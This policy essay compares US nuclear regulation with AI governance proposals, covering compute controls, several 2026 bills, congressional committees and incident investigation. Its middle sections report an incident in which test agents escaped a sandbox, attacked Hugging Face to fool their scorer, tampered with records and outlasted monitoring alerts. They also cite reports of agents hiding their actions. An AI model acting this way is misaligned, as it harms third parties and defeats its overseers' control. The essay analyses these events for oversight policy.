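Congress can create a new institution even when a regulator already exists, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Federal Aviation Administration already oversaw airport security when terrorists hijacked four airliners that day. Ten weeks later, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration to take over the work. The attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people, and few legislators wanted to defend the private screening companies that airlines had hired.

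The two nuclear cases therefore support only the modest claim that an existing regulator with broad legal powers gives Congress an easy alternative to building a new institution, and that Congress is more likely to take it if the harm is hard to see and private owners have a lot to lose.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the accident alone to predict how Americans might respond if an AI system visibly did serious damage. It suggests trying to influence the media beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction. One case cannot show whether this would work. The film *The China Syndrome* opened shortly before the accident, but opposition to nuclear power had been growing for a decade by then, so we cannot separate the film's effect from the effects of the accident and the earlier years of argument.

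## Could Congress treat AI as it treated the atom in 1946?

Congress could create a federal monopoly in 1946 because the government already owned the plants and the material. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, belongs to private companies with customers, lenders and shareholders. Congress is therefore very unlikely to copy the whole 1946 Act, but it could adopt parts of it. For example, it could control a scarce input without buying the companies that use it. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would do something similar.

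### Are advanced chips like fissionable material?

The controls on plutonium and enriched uranium worked because nobody could make a bomb without one or the other. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, which means either the amount of calculation used to train or run a model or the chips that perform it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

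Some bills define the most powerful models as those that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would take nearly 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. A company that wanted to finish in three months would need about 32,000.

A government could therefore miss a few hundred smuggled chips and still control training on this scale, whereas missing six kilograms of plutonium, about the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, could mean missing a bomb. Tens of thousands of chips also use as much electricity as a town, which makes them hard to hide. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan. The United States doesn't control that company's factories, but it also didn't own the Belgian Congo mines that supplied most of its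 uranium during the war.

Officials already count chips when they license exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Such records do not cover smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, and Commerce restricted exports to it only in November 2026. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres without importing any, whereas a foreign bomb programme could not have used plutonium from Hanford without physically obtaining it. Commerce addressed the rental loophole in an interim rule, also in November 2026.

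Trained models are much harder to control than chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. One or two servers can run it. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. If a company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

| | Fissionable material in 1946 | Advanced chips | Trained models |
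|---|---|---|---|
| **Can officials count it?** | Yes, by weight, in a few federal plants | Yes at the factory, less reliably after resale | They can count models that companies declare, but not copies |
| **Can people copy it?** | No | Only with an advanced factory | Yes, quickly and at almost no cost |
| **What could replace it?** | Nothing known at the time | More of the older chips, or methods that need less calculation | Another model with similar abilities |
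| **Civilian use** | Mostly research and medicine | Many kinds of commercial computing | Everyday use by businesses and the public |

Limits on compute also weaken as developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Competitors can train on a stronger model's answers too. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, told Deseret News that the Chinese company DeepSeek had put millions of questions to American models and used the answers. He predicted that testing the largest developers would therefore effectively test the smaller ones. That is doubtful, because a company can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards.

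Civilian use would be a greater obstacle. The 90-day wait before each new use of atomic energy was practical in 1946 because there was no industry to interrupt. A similar rule for AI would have to exempt existing uses or shut them down.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed controlling the physical supply more directly. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to a summary on congress.wiki (2026), the bill would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, workers and the environment. The Energy Department could inspect the sites and would publish a quarterly report on each. Companies could keep using the chips they already had.

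### What would public ownership cost?

Taxpayers had already paid for Oak Ridge and Hanford by 1946, but Congress would have to buy the AI companies' property. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or roughly $40 billion in today's money. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, around 18 times as much. Some of that money pays for things other than AI, and some of it goes abroad. The difference is smaller relative to the economy, since the Manhattan Project's cost equaled about 1 percent of a year's national output in 1945 and the companies' planned spending equals a little over 2 percent in 2026.

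The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually set the amount at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They generally ignore any fall in value caused by the planned takeover, so Congress could not lower the price by frightening investors with its plans.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, sold shares to the public in late 2026. CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland as calling it a $1 trillion offering, presumably meaning the value of the whole company. If Congress reused the compensation procedure from the 1946 Act and the government valued Anthropic at $800 billion, owners who rejected that figure would receive half of it, $400 billion, immediately and could sue for the remaining $600 billion of the $1 trillion.

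A President could not seize the companies without authority from Congress either. Truman tried to seize the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed that authority.

Restricting the companies would be much cheaper than buying them. In 1942 the government ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken over the mines. In 1928 the Court had let Virginia order people to cut down diseased cedar trees that threatened apple orchards, and the state did not have to pay for the trees' value. Courts can still treat a regulation as a taking that requires compensation if it goes too far. They consider the owner's losses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the kind of action the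 government took. AI companies would very probably sue over a long pause, but their claim would be weaker if they could keep selling existing models.

The government could also buy a share of a company. In remarks published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California noted that the government already owned nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. She called the Trump administration's purchases "socialism", the charge that Dewey Short had made against the 1946 bill. A bill that Sanders proposed in June 2026 would instead use a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public investment fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A tax does not normally require compensation, though opponents could argue that this one is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution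 requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

A third possibility is for the government to build its own AI laboratory. Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, notes in War on the Rocks that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. Congress would not have to compensate anyone to build such a laboratory, but private companies would keep their models and compete with it for chips and engineers.

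### Could Congress make AI secrets restricted data?

An AI law as broad as the 1946 rules on restricted data would cover the basic methods of building models. Researchers have published many of those methods and universities teach them, so it is too late to keep them from other countries.

Congress could more realistically protect the weights of particular models and the security measures around them. Howard Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, but nobody could work out a company's weights that way, because they come from a single training run. Companies already guard the weights of their best models as trade secrets. A rival could still train a similar model, but it would have to pay for the chips and do the work itself.

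In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable models, with an exception for weights that companies had already published. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. A ban on publishing weights inside the United States would raise the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but courts have not settled whether a file of weights counts as speech.

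The government might also have to pay for misusing a company's secrets. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property. It found that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential, but not for using data that a company had submitted, knowing the rules, in exchange for permission to sell its product. A law that required companies to hand over weights for testing would be less likely to leave the government owing compensation if it specified in advance how officials could use the weights.

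If Congress copied the 1946 ban on exchanging information with allies, it would damage existing safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico cited its results when he asked for a new committee on AI.

The law on restricted data may already apply to what AI models produce. Information can be restricted data even if no official has classified it, so a model that worked out a new way to enrich uranium might produce restricted data. No court has decided whether the law works that way. A company would have trouble checking its model's answers for restricted data, because it would need people with security clearances to compare them with classified information.

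### Three bills with atomic features

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed the most far-reaching of the three bills. They announced it on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet department has rules and a review process in place. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

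The ban's reach depends on how Congress defines superintelligence. The bill summary's definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably meet that test. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition, which requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. Roll Call describes a further ban on systems with warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

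The new department would monitor frontier models throughout their existence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawful work on nuclear weapons. The ordinary maximum prison term in the 1946 Act was five years.

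As in 1946, Congress would prohibit an activity first and decide later what to allow. But the AEC took over a programme that was already running, while the new department would start with no staff and a whole industry waiting for its rules. A President could prolong the pause by delaying appointments or end it quickly with weak rules.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had taken a more limited approach a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would put a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

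The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights when the department asked. They could not release a covered model, even for free, unless they complied, and breaking either rule would cost at least $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, which a company worth $1 trillion might be willing to pay. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, by contrast, set up a voluntary way for developers to share models with the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

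According to Biometric Update, the bill requires companies to take part in the programme before release, but not to pass its tests. Daniel Ho of Stanford University warned that testing before release is not enough, and wanted companies to report harmful events afterwards. A ban on release would do little to prevent accidents during a company's own tests, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

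The bill also includes the clearest reference to public ownership. Under its text on congress.wiki, the department must develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The department would only propose these options, so a takeover would need another law and money for compensation.

Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the narrowest bill on 29 July 2026. The AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act, or ATOMIC Act, would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test whether models could reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their safeguards or behave deceptively. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs' office, says the bill would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. Deseret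 News reports a second trigger based on training compute. It gives the figure as 10^26 operations per second, which is almost certainly a mistake for 10^26 operations in total.

Under the ATOMIC Act, an "AI nuclear incident" would include generating restricted data, helping to make a nuclear weapon, and loss of control over nuclear facilities. The Energy Department would report to Congress every year and recommend any further laws. Caprio said the bill was about research and did not put "guardrails" on AI. The national laboratories are well suited to this work because they already have people who know the classified information a model might reveal.

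| | Sanders-Casar | Hawley-Blumenthal | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Abilities that count as superintelligence, or as warning signs of it | More than 10^26 training operations | $2 billion invested in five years, or very high training compute |
| **Main power** | Ban, pause, and approval before release | Compulsory testing and access to weights | Nuclear-risk testing |
| **Who runs it** | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Department of Energy | Department of Energy laboratories |
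| **Duration** | Permanent ban; pause until rules are ready | Seven years unless renewed | Seven years |
| **Introduced** | September 2026, both chambers | September 2025, Senate | July 2026, House |

None of the three bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still counts the Sanders-Casar bill among the main proposals for the next Congress. All three will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

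The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so even united Democrats would need 31 more representatives and 11 more senators. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### Will there be another joint committee?

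Members of Congress are again arguing over which committee should handle a new technology. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, a Republican who had led the House's AI task force, told Axios in February 2025 that he wanted a House select committee on AI. The House had not created one by December 2026. In 1945, the Senate set up McMahon's special committee within 11 weeks of Hiroshima.

House Democrats created a party commission on AI in December 2025. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2025) announced that the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees would be among its co-chairs, so the existing committees had a say from the start. But a party commission cannot send a bill to the House floor.

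In September 2026 two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Luján, separately asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI. Luján argued that AI touches national security, energy, finance and many other subjects, and "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). He thought task forces had helped members learn about AI but could not build lasting expertise. He did not specify the committee's membership or jurisdiction, according to the same article.

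After the elections, the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates, Charles Schumer and Van Hollen, to support a select committee. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ron Wyden of Oregon, an incoming chairman, wanted to see the details, and that Sanders, another incoming chairman, did not immediately endorse the select committee. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

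Schumer won on 1 December and had not said whether he supported a new committee. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who was due to become Speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. The House authorises its committees when it adopts its rules for the new Congress, so it could decide as early as January, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). A joint committee would also need the Senate's agreement.

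The resistance is easy to understand. In 1945 hardly anyone in Congress had worked on atomic energy, so few members had much to lose. By 2026, however, several committees were working on AI bills. Lofgren, who was expected to chair the House Science Committee, named AI as one of three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. The chairmen can also reasonably argue that a finance committee understands banks better than an AI committee would.

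Supporters have tried to reassure them by asking for less power. Luján wrote that his committee would "complement, not displace" the existing ones. Van Hollen likewise said his joint committee would not take over their legislative work, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). But McMahon's special committee and the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were powerful because they could send bills to the floor. A panel that could only hold hearings and make recommendations would be closer to the study committee that Vandenberg failed to get in 1945.

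There is some evidence that advice alone achieves little. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that earlier working groups and committees on AI produced only basic proposals and road maps. A weaker joint committee could still be useful if its members and staff could see classified test results and the companies' confidential reports. It would also be less likely than the old Joint Committee to become an industry's protector, because other committees would keep their power over bills.

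### Does the comparison help?

People who favour the comparison use it to support different policies. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who also sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic in The National Interest, calls for a single set of federal rules that encourages private companies to develop AI. Its model is the 1954 Act, which let companies own reactors under federal supervision.

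De La Bruyère and Picarsic make a good case that a clear federal system can help an industry grow, since utilities would not have invested in reactors without knowing the rules. But they are too generous in crediting the 1954 system with developing nuclear technology safely, because the AEC let the Detroit reactor go ahead despite its own experts' doubts.

An article in Mint argues that the atomic and AI projects are "polar opposites", because the government began and ran the first and understood the science behind it. This is a strong objection to copying the government monopoly, but a weaker one to copying the regulation of private reactors, which, like AI, the government had not built. The government's understanding was also limited. Congress admitted in the 1946 Act that it could not foresee the effects of civilian atomic energy. AI developers are in a worse position, because they often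 can't predict what a new model can do until they train and test it.

Gibbons accepts that the comparison draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, but she thinks it fails when people liken the head of an AI company to a President. Voters choose the President, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order to launch nuclear weapons, whereas executives who decide to release a model answer to investors and shareholders. Supporters of a 1946-style law could use this difference to argue for public control, and Gibbons herself wants oversight that applies to every company.

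Gibbons also points to what the Defense Department calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces guard the weapons and try to prevent anyone from using them without permission, whereas AI companies make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. She thinks advanced models would need equally strict control if they are as dangerous as some experts claim, but she doubts this is possible because the models spread so widely.

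Her doubt is well founded for published weights. It applies less to an unreleased model, because its weights are still on a limited number of computers that its developer controls. Gibbons recommends more secure test environments, strict limits on AI that improves itself and, where necessary, delays before release. A government could require all of these without owning the model.

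## What would a Three Mile Island response look like for an AI accident?

After Three Mile Island, Congress could leave most of the reform to the NRC because every power reactor already needed a federal licence. Within two months the agency had ordered the owners of similar reactors to keep them shut until they made changes. No federal law requires a licence for frontier AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided for itself which work to stop and when to resume it.

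The government has some power over AI companies. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to slow down two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over security concerns. But Congress designed export controls to keep technology from foreign buyers, so they are a clumsy way to make an American company run its tests safely.

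### The breach of Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could solve cybersecurity problems, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, where developers store and share AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Outside researchers concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

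OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, count 64 days from the first warning until OpenAI found the last running copy of the research model. On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed activity on an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised no need to stop the test. A second alert on 5 July showed that someone or something had gained an administrator's control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the break-in began three days later.

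At Davis-Besse in 1977, the warning had to pass from one utility to another through a manufacturer and a regulator, whereas most of OpenAI's warnings never had to leave the company. A wider warning had come in May 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a report that month by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, agents escaped from test environments or hid what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR information for the report.

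The breach exposed passwords and files but injured nobody. Like the radiation from Three Mile Island, this kind of harm is hard to see. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2026) that the incident might not lead to regulation by itself, although it followed others that had alarmed American policymakers.

### Who investigated, and what could they see?

OpenAI investigated itself, with outside advisers and under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune (2026). It also asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. Three researchers did the work. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

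The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The Kemeny Commission had no such record of the operators' thinking, though a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acted. METR called the access an excellent precedent.

But OpenAI decided which events the researchers could examine. Forlini says these ran from 7 to 13 July, while a letter from Representative Casar's office says they began on 26 June. Both periods exclude the first warning in May. According to Nguyen and colleagues, METR's report also did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how much the agents had compromised, or whether OpenAI had investigated properly. The researchers had so much material that they used AI agents to analyse much of it, and they warned that those agents had worse judgement than people.

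The Kemeny Commission also started without the power to compel testimony, but it had that power eight weeks after the accident. Alabama's attorney general moved faster, announcing a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, six weeks after the breach ended (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The subpoena relies on the state's law against deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). That law can help him find out whether OpenAI misled people or broke other state rules, but it is less suited to finding out how training produced the agents' behaviour.

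Other states also investigated OpenAI. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reports an inquiry by 15 Republican attorneys general, and California issued its own subpoena. In Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*, the lawyer Ashley Taylor calls state attorneys general "de facto AI regulators" in the absence of federal legislation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating companies across the AI industry.

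Senators also acted without waiting for a new commission. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the METR and Redwood review. The next day Josh Hawley opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee he chaired, which handles disaster management. Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. The company replied that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

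| Investigator | Authority | Access |
|---|---|---|
| **Kemeny Commission, 1979** | Executive order, then subpoena power from Congress | Sworn testimony and documents from the companies and the NRC |
| **METR and Redwood, 2026** | OpenAI's invitation | Six days on site, with data from a limited period |
| **Alabama's attorney general, 2026** | State consumer law | Documents and answers demanded by subpoena |
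| **Hawley's subcommittee, 2026** | The Senate's power to investigate | Answers requested by letter at first |

Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so work on the subject will probably continue. But a committee has to fit an investigation around its other work, and its members have to run for re-election.

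OpenAI named four outside assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones found the terms much narrower. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds and choose which employees Apollo interviews. Transluce can see only what OpenAI has approved in advance.

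### A permanent federal investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena have proposed a new federal body to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported the proposal in September, along with the warning that the harms had been limited so far but "luck is no substitute for the law".

The closest existing model for investigating an AI accident is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents. It can subpoena witnesses and examine wreckage without the airline's permission. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s, so it can criticise the aviation regulator as well as the airlines. Lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

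Investigating an AI accident would require more than documents. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Investigators might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The law would have to require companies to preserve the exact version of the model involved in the accident, because a later version might behave differently.

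Recruitment would be difficult because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for or have ties to the companies that build them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have also attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. The Kemeny Commission faced a similar shortage in 1979 and borrowed many of its staff from other agencies.

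A transport investigator can only make recommendations and relies on regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration to turn them into rules. An AI investigator would have to send its recommendations to the companies or to Congress. It could still have published the warnings METR collected in May, and it would have had the authority to check whether the companies had left anything out.

A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress quickly. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members from both parties. But a caucus is an informal group of legislators and cannot subpoena anyone.

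### Were OpenAI's managers to blame?

Nguyen and colleagues object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it can make an ordinary management failure look like a mystery. They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened some of the rules and restarted the test after an alert. They say investigators should start with those decisions, because a company can defend itself more easily when discussion centres on its model's strange behaviour. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, likewise calls the breach a foreseeable failure of private decision-making.

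Scott Bessent, the Trump administration's Treasury Secretary, agreed that the Hugging Face breach was the responsibility of "the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). He also ruled out relieving AI companies of liability. Yildirim pointed out that the administration had taken little action to hold OpenAI legally responsible.

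The case against the managers is strong, since OpenAI conceded in its own report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. In March 1979, James Creswell could take his worries about Davis-Besse to two NRC commissioners, but an AI researcher with similar worries has no federal licensing agency to go to.

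But an inquiry into management alone would miss part of the cause. OpenAI's managers did not ask the agents to tamper with records of their own actions or attack another company. If training made that behaviour more likely, better supervision would catch it sooner but not remove it. It is hard to separate the people's mistakes from the machine's faults, as it was with the misleading indicator light at Three Mile Island.

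The breach also happened before OpenAI had released the research model. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) conclude that the government should regulate how companies develop and test models, because a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the investigations to look for systemic failures and lay the groundwork for regulation.

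### Could AI companies run their own INPO?

The nuclear utilities created INPO because an accident at one company threatened them all, and part of that threat was financial. Since 1975, every reactor owner has been required to contribute a set amount if an accident at any reactor costs more than that plant's insurance covers. AI companies have no comparable duty to pay for one another's accidents. The public may direct some of its anger at all of them, but a customer who stops trusting OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google, so one company's accident can help its rivals.

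Competition also makes it harder to share information. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing a team from another utility how they ran their plants. AI companies guard their training methods from one another, and agreements to slow down together could break antitrust law. According to Yildirim, some people in Washington and the industry accused the companies of using safety to seek an antitrust exemption.

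An insurer also took INPO's grades into account. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. Companies might be more careful if they had to pay for accidents themselves, but these exclusions don't give any outside body the influence that INPO had over utilities. A very large AI company can also go without insurance more easily than a utility with a single reactor.

The third support was the NRC, which shut Peach Bottom after INPO's private criticism had failed. An AI industry body could expel a member, but no regulator could then stop the company from training its next model. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* makes broadly this objection to an alliance that Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced after the breach.

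The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump, has the same weakness. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures are sensible, and a board committee might have led someone senior to ask why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. Being voluntary doesn't by itself make the accord inadequate, since INPO was voluntary too. But a utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance, and a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

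Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The companies INPO inspected also funded it, but because all of them contributed, no single utility could take away most of its money.

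### What would the FRONTIER Act change?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote H.R. 9925, the main bill on reporting and audits. Representative Lieu's office said a bipartisan group of six House members proposed it days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

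A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Four kinds of event would count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model
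- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test for such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Companies would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the government could learn of an AI equivalent of Davis-Besse. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

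The bill does not define "loss of control", and how that term is defined matters more than the 72-hour deadline. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 5 July as a loss of control, its report would have been due on 8 July, two days before the break-in. If it had waited until it confirmed its agents' role on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

Developers would report incidents confidentially, and large ones would also send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. The Under Secretary would have to review the incident reports and could not publish anything that exposed trade secrets. Congress would get anonymised totals once a year from 2028. But the bill doesn't require anyone to warn other developers promptly, whereas the NRC's office for analysing reactor failures sent its lessons to the other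 plants.

The bill would require two kinds of audit. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety plan. Once its revenue passed $5 billion and its AI spending reached $10 billion, it would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough. The second audit addresses one of the Kemeny Commission's main criticisms, that people assumed a plant was safe if it met the rules.

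The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff, report at least every six months, and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. It would have to disclose any important limit on its access. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident. Under these terms, if OpenAI had kept the May warning out of the review, the government would have found out.

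However, the company would choose and pay its verifier. The verifier would also have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, which is partly a political judgement. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main reason to be strict would be fear of losing their licence. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

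In an emergency, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violations could cost $10 million a day. But the Secretary would first have to determine that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face breach probably fell short of that. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of such a risk, and would probably rule out using export controls instead.

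The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the Under Secretary and pay a fee, but they would not need approval to train or release a model. The government would gain more information and the power to stop work in an emergency, but it would still lack the ordinary licensing power that the NRC used in 1979.

### Could a state do what New York did at Shoreham?

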